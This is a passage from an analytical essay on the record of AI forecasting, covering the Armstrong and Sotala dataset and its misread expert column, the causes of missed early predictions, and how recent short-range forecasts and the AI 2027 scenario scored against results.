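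Dating many of the statements required judgement. Simon's "within twenty years" becomes 1980 if it names an end date, but 1970, the midpoint, if it describes a range that starts in 1960. The research group AI Impacts later described a similar problem in its *MIRI AI predictions dataset* (2015), where it explains that one person might say "in about 100 years" and another "within about 100 years" and mean much the same thing, yet this method could date their predictions 50 years apart.

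The predicted dates varied so widely that experts were commonly 50 years apart. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the forecast, which fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career, though the figures can't show whether anyone had this motive. Among the 15 predictions that had already failed, the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date followed a similar pattern.

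The other belief, known as the Maes-Garreau law, was that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts ran another test of whether people predict that AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If they did, older forecasters would give shorter waits than younger ones. In an edited version of the data, the correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero, so the predictions don't fit this pattern.

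### The misread column

The finding that attracted the most attention was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. If training in AI makes no difference to a forecast, there is little reason to seek forecasts from AI researchers in particular.

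The comparison was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that she couldn't find a column in the published spreadsheet that recorded who was an expert. A column labelled "expert authority" had exactly 62 entries, but it marked predictions that rested on an expert's judgement without further reasons. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument was therefore grouped with the non-experts, and a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could count as an expert.

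Several people, including Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general AI, was among the non-experts. The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article.

After Grace found the mistake, Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation and recalculated the figures. "AGI researchers" here means people working specifically on general AI, and "AI researchers" means the rest of the field.

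| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, and their forecasts look more like those of futurists. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose it as a career, or working on it may make them optimistic. But AI Impacts' edited data include only 13 forecasts from AGI researchers, so one forecast changes that group's share by about eight percentage points.

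Sotala accepts the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* but argues that the paper's broader conclusion survives, because experts still disagreed widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and psychologists would expect poor judgement on a task where people get almost no feedback. He is right that none of this depends on the misread column. The cluster at 16 to 25 years doesn't depend on it either, because it appears when all 95 predictions are counted together. But the corrected table removes the reason for treating AI researchers' forecasts as no different from anyone else's. It doesn't show that researchers' forecasts are more accurate, since nearly all the dates were still in the future.

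### A narrow sample

The data have a weakness that no correction to the columns could fix. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the edited collection and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews by one man, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. (He lists another 29 as "other", which would make 75. A figure of 19 would fit both his total and his percentage, so 29 is probably a slip.)

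The futurists read and answered one another, so their forecasts aren't 18 independent opinions. The people who built the collection also belonged to the same community. The Singularity Institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser thinks that a search by people from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts. The forecasts may cluster around 20 years partly because of this community's habits.

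People who publicly predict when AGI will arrive also tend to expect it sooner than their peers do. AI Impacts compared public forecasts with surveys of similar groups and found that about half the surveys gave noticeably later dates, with an overall difference of around a decade. Someone who thinks AGI is 60 years away will say so in a survey but is unlikely to write an article about it. A history built from published predictions therefore makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

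### Checking LeCun's 12 to 15 years

In March 2024, LeCun said that people had been wrong about imminent AGI for 12 to 15 years, a period that began between 2009 and 2012. Testing this claim requires forecasts from those years whose deadlines have passed, and there are fewer of them than his remark suggests.

Armstrong and Sotala mention a 2011 prediction by J. Storrs Hall that AIs would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade. The tracker Boys Who Cried AI lists Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 goal for Facebook to beat human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition in five to ten years. It also lists Elon Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years.

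Musk made three more forecasts in 2024. In March he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (FOX 35 Orlando, *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*). In April he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would become smarter than humans around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). By October he was predicting that AI would be able to do anything a human can within another year or two (Fortune, 2024).

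| Forecaster and year | What should arrive | Deadline | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, 2011 | AIs replacing scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, 2016 | Better than human senses, language and general cognition | 2026 at the latest | Not fully met |
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, March and April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed by most definitions |
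| Musk, October 2024 | AI that can do anything a human can | October 2026 | Missed, at least for physical work |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | AI that matches any person | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, 2024 | AGI | 2029 to 2034 | Not yet due |

By March 2024, only Hall's deadline had clearly passed. Other forecasts also failed between 2009 and 2024, but they were made before 2009. Boys Who Cried AI lists Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by about 2010, and a 1993 forecast by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years. LeCun's claim is therefore well supported if he meant that people kept missing their dates during those years, but much less so if he meant that people were predicting imminent AGI at the time. Among the forecasts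 made since 2000 in AI Impacts' data, which stop soon after LeCun's period begins, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, neither of which was imminent.

LeCun may have been thinking of conversations, funding pitches and conference talks, which databases of published predictions mostly miss. Nobody can check those now.

More forecasts have failed since the interview, which supports his side of the argument, but nearly all of them were Musk's. Four missed forecasts by one man who keeps renewing the same prediction are much weaker evidence about AI forecasters in general than four misses by different people. Musk's misses may also have been narrow. If he was right when he said on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, his deadline of late 2025 was only 11 months too early. And if AGI already existed in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig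 argued, his 2024 forecasts may have been too late.

LeCun also said that the errors were systematic, which implies that most of them were in the same direction. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an automatically compiled list, includes 44 failed predictions about AI of all kinds. Six were Musk's, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. But people who think AGI is far off seldom set a deadline that can expire, so a list of missed deadlines will always contain mostly optimistic predictions.

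Kurzweil's forecast is the best-known one still to be settled. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala quoted his prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Good postponed his date by 15 years in little more than a decade, but in 2024 Kurzweil was still predicting 2029.

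## Why the early dates were wrong

Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 40. Critics and historians have proposed several causes for such errors. Each explains some of the missed dates, but progress since about 2010 suggests that some critics overstated their case.

### Chess and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus proposed one cause in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), before Simon's ten years were up. He described the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation: researchers quickly got a program to do a simple version of a task, announced that the full version was close, and then got stuck.

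In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six chessboard, and a year later another played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw then wrote their own chess program. They claimed that only "moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from the abilities Simon had predicted. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat their program in 35 moves.

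Two other researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy.

Dreyfus thought chess programs would get stuck because the possibilities multiply fast. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead means examining 900 positions, and looking six ahead means 729 million. A good player notices that a rook is undefended and only then starts working through moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and he believed digital computers could only count out.

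Dreyfus was right that the chess deadline would pass and that translation was much harder than its promoters claimed. But he concluded that the boundary of what computers could do "is near". *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts his 1967 loss to MacHack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. That year the program earned a tournament rating of 1400, which the Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) equates with a good high-school player. Thirty years later Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second.

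Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Muehlhauser is more charitable, and thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. But Dreyfus also wrote that further progress needed computers "of an entirely different sort", which fits Papert's reading better.

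The early chess programs were first steps toward playing chess well. But Muehlhauser found a larger hope in a history of the field, that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Dreyfus's tree analogy fits that hope, because Deep Blue played championship chess and couldn't do anything else.

The names researchers choose can make a simple version of an ability look like the whole ability. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programs with a part labelled "UNDERSTAND". He suggested renaming it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. McDermott called this habit of naming "wishful mnemonics". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists it, along with first-step thinking, among four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. She points out that a program can beat people on a test of "reading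 comprehension" by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

However, the first-step fallacy is hard to recognise at the time. One of Mitchell's examples was the description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step toward general intelligence. That description looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2021, because GPT-3's successors have written software and solved research-level mathematics problems.

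### Easy for people, hard for machines

People tend to judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it feels to them. Recognising a friend across the street feels easier than multiplying two six-digit numbers, but only because the brain handles sight and movement mostly unconsciously. Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because evolution had been improving the senses and muscles for a billion years.

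The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, is a good example of the mistake. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester wanted ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that this confidence was understandable. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody had strong reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. But the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory, so the plan also assumed that most of what the brain does was unnecessary.

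Simon later made a similar assumption explicit. He said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, which he said was the time it takes to recognise your mother. That left out the abilities Moravec considered hardest.

Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to dates, though. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that had proved hardest for machines, and ChatGPT came out the next year. One likely reason machines learned conversation before handling objects is that companies could collect trillions of words of text but had far fewer recordings of robots. If so, the supply of training data may be a better predictor of which ability comes next than how long ago the ability evolved. The paradox also leaves out everything that is easy for both people and machines, such as adding up a short bill.

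### Faster computers

Another group of forecasters estimated the brain's computing power and worked out when computers would match it. If B is the brain's number of operations per second, C is a current computer's, and computers double in speed every d years, the wait is

years = d × log₂(B/C)

If computers are 1,000 times slower than the brain and double in speed every two years, they will catch up in about 20 years. If the brain is 100 times more powerful than the forecaster thought, that adds only about 13 years. Such forecasts can therefore look reliable despite large errors, but they assume that a fast enough computer will be intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala call this type of forecast "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles regularly.

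Moravec used this method in 1988 to forecast humanlike computers by about 2010. Computers did get much faster, but no humanlike machine appeared. Setting the target by counting the brain's operations assumes that having a body, and years of using it, contributes nothing essential to intelligence. This is another of the fallacies Mitchell describes, that intelligence is all in the brain.

The commercial boom of the 1980s shows that faster computers could not supply missing knowledge. The specialists who wrote rules for expert systems left out things they didn't realise they knew. A removal expert might write a rule for which boxes to load first but never think to add that a piano won't fit in a car. A faster computer would only apply the incomplete rules sooner. In a 1984 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and his fellow researcher Roger Schank said that these systems mostly used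 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They expected real advances to require breakthroughs in programming.

For neural networks, however, computing power was a large part of what was missing. In the 1980s and 1990s they worked well on simple examples but couldn't be scaled up to complicated ones. Mitchell attributes their success since about 2010 to huge amounts of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The people who extrapolated computing power had therefore identified something necessary that Dreyfus had ignored, but they mistakenly treated it as enough. A 1988 expert system running on a modern chip would still lack common sense, and the transformer did not exist until 2017.

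### Forecasting without feedback

A weather forecaster learns within a day or so whether a prediction was right, while someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years for one result. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research to list ten conditions that affect how well experts judge. The last column applies the six most relevant conditions to AGI.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when | Forecasting AGI |
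|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get none | The result may take decades |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Nobody has a series of earlier AGIs to learn from |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't | They can, but the list of parts may be incomplete |
| Objective analysis is available | They have only subjective analysis | They can measure trends, but not how close a trend is to AGI |
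| They agree on what they are judging | They disagree | They use different definitions |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People do expect errors |

Only the last row is clearly favourable. But experts can improve their chances by breaking the problem down or by making short-term predictions that test the same reasoning.

People who forecast their own work are also prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. They imagine the steps going as planned and leave out the delays. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross to show that project managers often estimate well, provided they aren't directly involved.

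In 1960, soon after his geometry program had proved some simple theorems, Herbert Gelernter wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus reported that 1963 had passed without this happening.

The planning fallacy better explains why a three-year project takes six years than why machines still can't do all human work 66 years after Simon's 20-year forecast. It also applies poorly to people who were forecasting someone else's research. Lack of feedback explains more cases, but feedback doesn't always help. In 1957, a translation researcher predicted that a device able to read a whole printed page at a glance would exist within about two years. In 1959, Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, reported an estimate of five years, which was also too short.

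Some forecasters also judge their own predictions generously. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess the predictions Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. The volunteers rated the predictions true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, while a review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 127 of 147 as correct.

### Money and memorable quotations

A researcher who promises results in five years may get a grant that one who promises them in 50 would not. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, described this pressure to Fortune in 1982. "We're being whipsawed by our history," he said. When money was hard to get, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Money was now plentiful, and he feared that the fashion for AI would create romantic hopes and then another great disappointment.

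A much earlier example is the perceptron, a simple neural network that the US Navy demonstrated in 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only a narrow range of problems, and most funding for neural networks soon ended.

Publicity also affects which forecasts people remember, because bolder ones make better stories. Muehlhauser quotes Shannon telling a panel in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought on computers had so far had only "qualified success". Mitchell quotes Shannon saying the same year that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

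Incentives explain less of the error than they seem to. Dreyfus accused Simon and his colleagues of keeping quiet about their difficulties, but Papert replied that much of Dreyfus's evidence came from problems Simon and Newell had published themselves. Winston's remark, made while the field was attracting money, was also a warning against exaggeration. He and others had good reason to protect the field from another collapse. Mitchell recalls that when she finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

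### From a demonstration to dependable use

A demonstration has to work only a few times, in conditions its makers choose. If a car makes a serious mistake on one trip in 10,000, a demonstration of 100 trips has a 99% chance of showing none. At the same rate, a service with 51,000 rides a day would have about five. Much of the work in building self-driving cars is getting from a successful demonstration to a reliable service.

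Several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020, and in 2016 Business Insider predicted that ten million would be on the road by then. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Teslas with full self-driving software within a year. Mitchell reported in 2021 that none of these predictions had come true.

By late 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary service in some cities. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas by November, up from 42 in May. But the International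 Energy Agency puts the worldwide total at about 8,000 robotaxis in 20 cities, according to Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* (in Greek). That is less than a thousandth of the ten million once expected by 2020.

The remaining problems come mostly from unusual conditions. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) describes a recall in May, after floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road, and notes that both companies have concentrated on warm southern states. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) (in Bulgarian) reports that the company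 suspended passenger trips on freeways in every market. Waymo's rival Zoox is expanding cautiously in Los Angeles County. Its first passengers there are employees and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

Self-driving cars therefore arrived years late and only in limited areas. LeCun's complaint that no car can drive itself in all conditions is still correct. But someone who took the missed deadlines of 2020 as evidence that the technology didn't work would also have been wrong.

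Radiology shows a different gap, between doing one task and doing a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Turing Award, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. The longer deadline ran out in late 2026, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of radiology posts. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

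Many programs can find a particular abnormality in a scan about as well as a specialist. A radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with earlier ones, carries out some procedures and explains the results to other doctors. A program that reads scans well in one hospital can also fail in another. If the sickest patients in the training data all had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, the program may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, which Mitchell calls shortcut learning. Such faults may be fixable, as many of the early faults in driverless cars were, but Hinton's forecast allowed no time for fixing them or for testing the result on patients.

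### Which causes still affect forecasts

Two of these causes have clearly weakened. Researchers now test a single model on mathematics, programming, law and unfamiliar games, so they are less likely than in the 1950s to mistake skill at one game for general intelligence. Computing power is also a better basis for a forecast than it was in 1988, because several abilities have improved as companies trained larger models. But forecasters still can't use it to date abilities that may need a new idea, such as learning every day without forgetting.

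Lack of feedback is now less of a problem for short-term forecasts. A prediction about next year's test scores can be checked within a year, so a forecaster who is always wrong can find out early in a career. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on AGI itself, and people who define AGI differently may not agree on whether a forecast was right.

Moravec's paradox still applies to any forecast that includes physical work. It applies much less to Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029, because his definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks. The gap between a demonstration and dependable use affects both kinds of forecast.

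Forecasters are probably under as much pressure to name bold dates as they have ever been. Many who now forecast AGI within a few years lead or work for companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress, while LeCun has the opposite incentive. A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late.

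## Short-range forecasts checked against results

Short-range forecasts of single abilities provide feedback that forecasts of AGI dates do not, and several groups have collected and scored them since 2021. Most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but some prominent people close to the AI industry overestimated it.

### Forecasts of mathematics scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI system would have on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had collected, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

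When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and they predicted 12.7% for June 2022. The score had reached 50.3% by then, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely.

Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could be, which may explain some of this overconfidence. But Steinhardt also commissioned a MATH forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

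The one-year error was so large partly because Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on the date the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. Progress on the other two tests was less surprising. Scores for recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than expected, while scores for recognising images altered to fool the model rose somewhat more slowly.

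Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Both forecasts were good, and the public forecasting site Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU, with a middle estimate of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

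The contest also excluded some results that users could get from AI. A version of GPT-4 that could run code soon scored 84.3% on MATH, but the score didn't count because the rules allowed no calculators.

### Specialists and superforecasters

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate and other fields, as well as superforecasters, people with strong records on many kinds of question. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

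| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One result with a 9% chance would prove little, because things that unlikely do happen. But by the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four results happening was at most 2.3%, the chance of the least likely one. It would have been less than one in 30,000 if the results were independent, but they weren't, because better language models help with all four.

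Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI specialists' better forecasts may therefore be due as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it.

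Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. But a trend drawn through the MATH scores just before Minerva would have missed the jump in scores that Minerva achieved.

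### LeCun's object on a table

In an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022, LeCun made a testable claim of his own about what language models would never learn. He described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. To a person, it is obvious that the object will move too. LeCun said he believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as an imaginary "GPT-5000".

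ChatGPT came out that November, and GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, handled questions like this easily. A model can learn the rule without anyone writing it down, because people write about trays, ships and coffee that spilled when somebody bumped the table, and a model that predicts such sentences well will pick up some of the physics behind them. LeCun's interview is public, so a correct answer to his exact question could come from memory, but models can also answer when the object is a phone on a tray or a suitcase on a trolley.

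LeCun was wrong about what text contains. He also chose a poor example, because a language model can learn to explain a fact that he could explain to an interviewer in two sentences. Predicting how far a particular cup will slide, or whether it will tip over, is much harder to learn from text. The near-chance scores on IntPhys 2, the test with videos of possible and impossible events, suggest models still had trouble with physical prediction in 2025. His claim about the table failed, but his wider argument that machines need to learn from more than text could still be right.

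### A closer set of forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did much better at predicting 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than most people did.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
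|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer screen | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey began, which gave the forecasters some help. o3 raised the record on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Still, only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on breaking into computers.

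The survey's respondents predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than test results. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

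Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, made new predictions in January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her end-of-year forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low.

### Amodei and the 90% forecast

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. But the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

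The best-known example is from March 2025, when Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By September 2025, when the six months ended, people were still writing far more than a tenth of the world's code. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That was a much weaker claim, because he hadn't limited the original forecast to companies unusually keen on AI. Nobody keeps a reliable count of all new code, so it is hard to say exactly how late he was.

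Even if Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had been right, AI would have been doing less than 90% of a programmer's job. He said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. Suppose they spend 30% of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading other people's work and testing. If AI instantly wrote 90% of the code, it would save 27% of their time, and they would finish about 1.4 times as much work.

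*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and marks it as false. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude announced their proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, less than 11 months after the deadline. McLau was wrong about the company and the year, but much closer than a forecaster who thought such a result was decades away.

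### The grading of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in unusual detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027. They called 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median forecasts were later. The scenario is easy to check because it also includes many specific claims about 2025 and 2026.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the claims about 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a pace for each measurable claim, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65, so a year of the scenario takes roughly 18 months. One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached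 $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

The overall figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged the results by category to keep that topic from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published, but that curve contained an error. The growth was 1.04 times the pace their model had actually implied. The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions correct, including its account of AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use.

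Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated a pace of 70% to 90%, and used 75% for their own forecasts. They had removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench Verified, so the increase from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up. Some of the scenario's events for mid-2026 hadn't happened at all. China, for example, had not merged its AI companies' work into a single national effort.

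By November, part of the *AI 2027* scenario looked too slow. METR had found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic and thought that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's share would make research only about 1.24 times as fast, and the five-month lead might disappear.

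The forecasters published their predictions and explained their scoring, so others can dispute it. But people who grade their own forecasts can always score themselves generously. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that also grades its own predictions, counted two hits, five partial successes and three misses among its ten predictions from 2025. It advises readers to treat the partial successes with suspicion.

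### How the choice of tests affects the record

Forecasting contests need questions with clear answers, so they mostly use tests that a computer can mark. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so the abilities that are easiest to forecast and score are often the easiest to train. Organising a house move, by contrast, has no public leaderboard for companies to compete on.

Once a test becomes well known, companies have a reason to work on it directly. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified because AI companies featured it in their announcements and had staff working to raise their scores on it. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading tests within two years of release, and that questions from widely used tests have appeared in training data. A forecaster who ignores these effects will predict scores that are too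 low, even if they understand perfectly how fast AI is improving in general.

This means that scored forecasts cover an unrepresentative sample of what AI would need to do. It doesn't make every test score rise quickly, since scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of both the survey's forecast and the one in *AI 2027*. Progress on altered images in Steinhardt's contest may have been slower because companies have less reason to compete over what that test measures.

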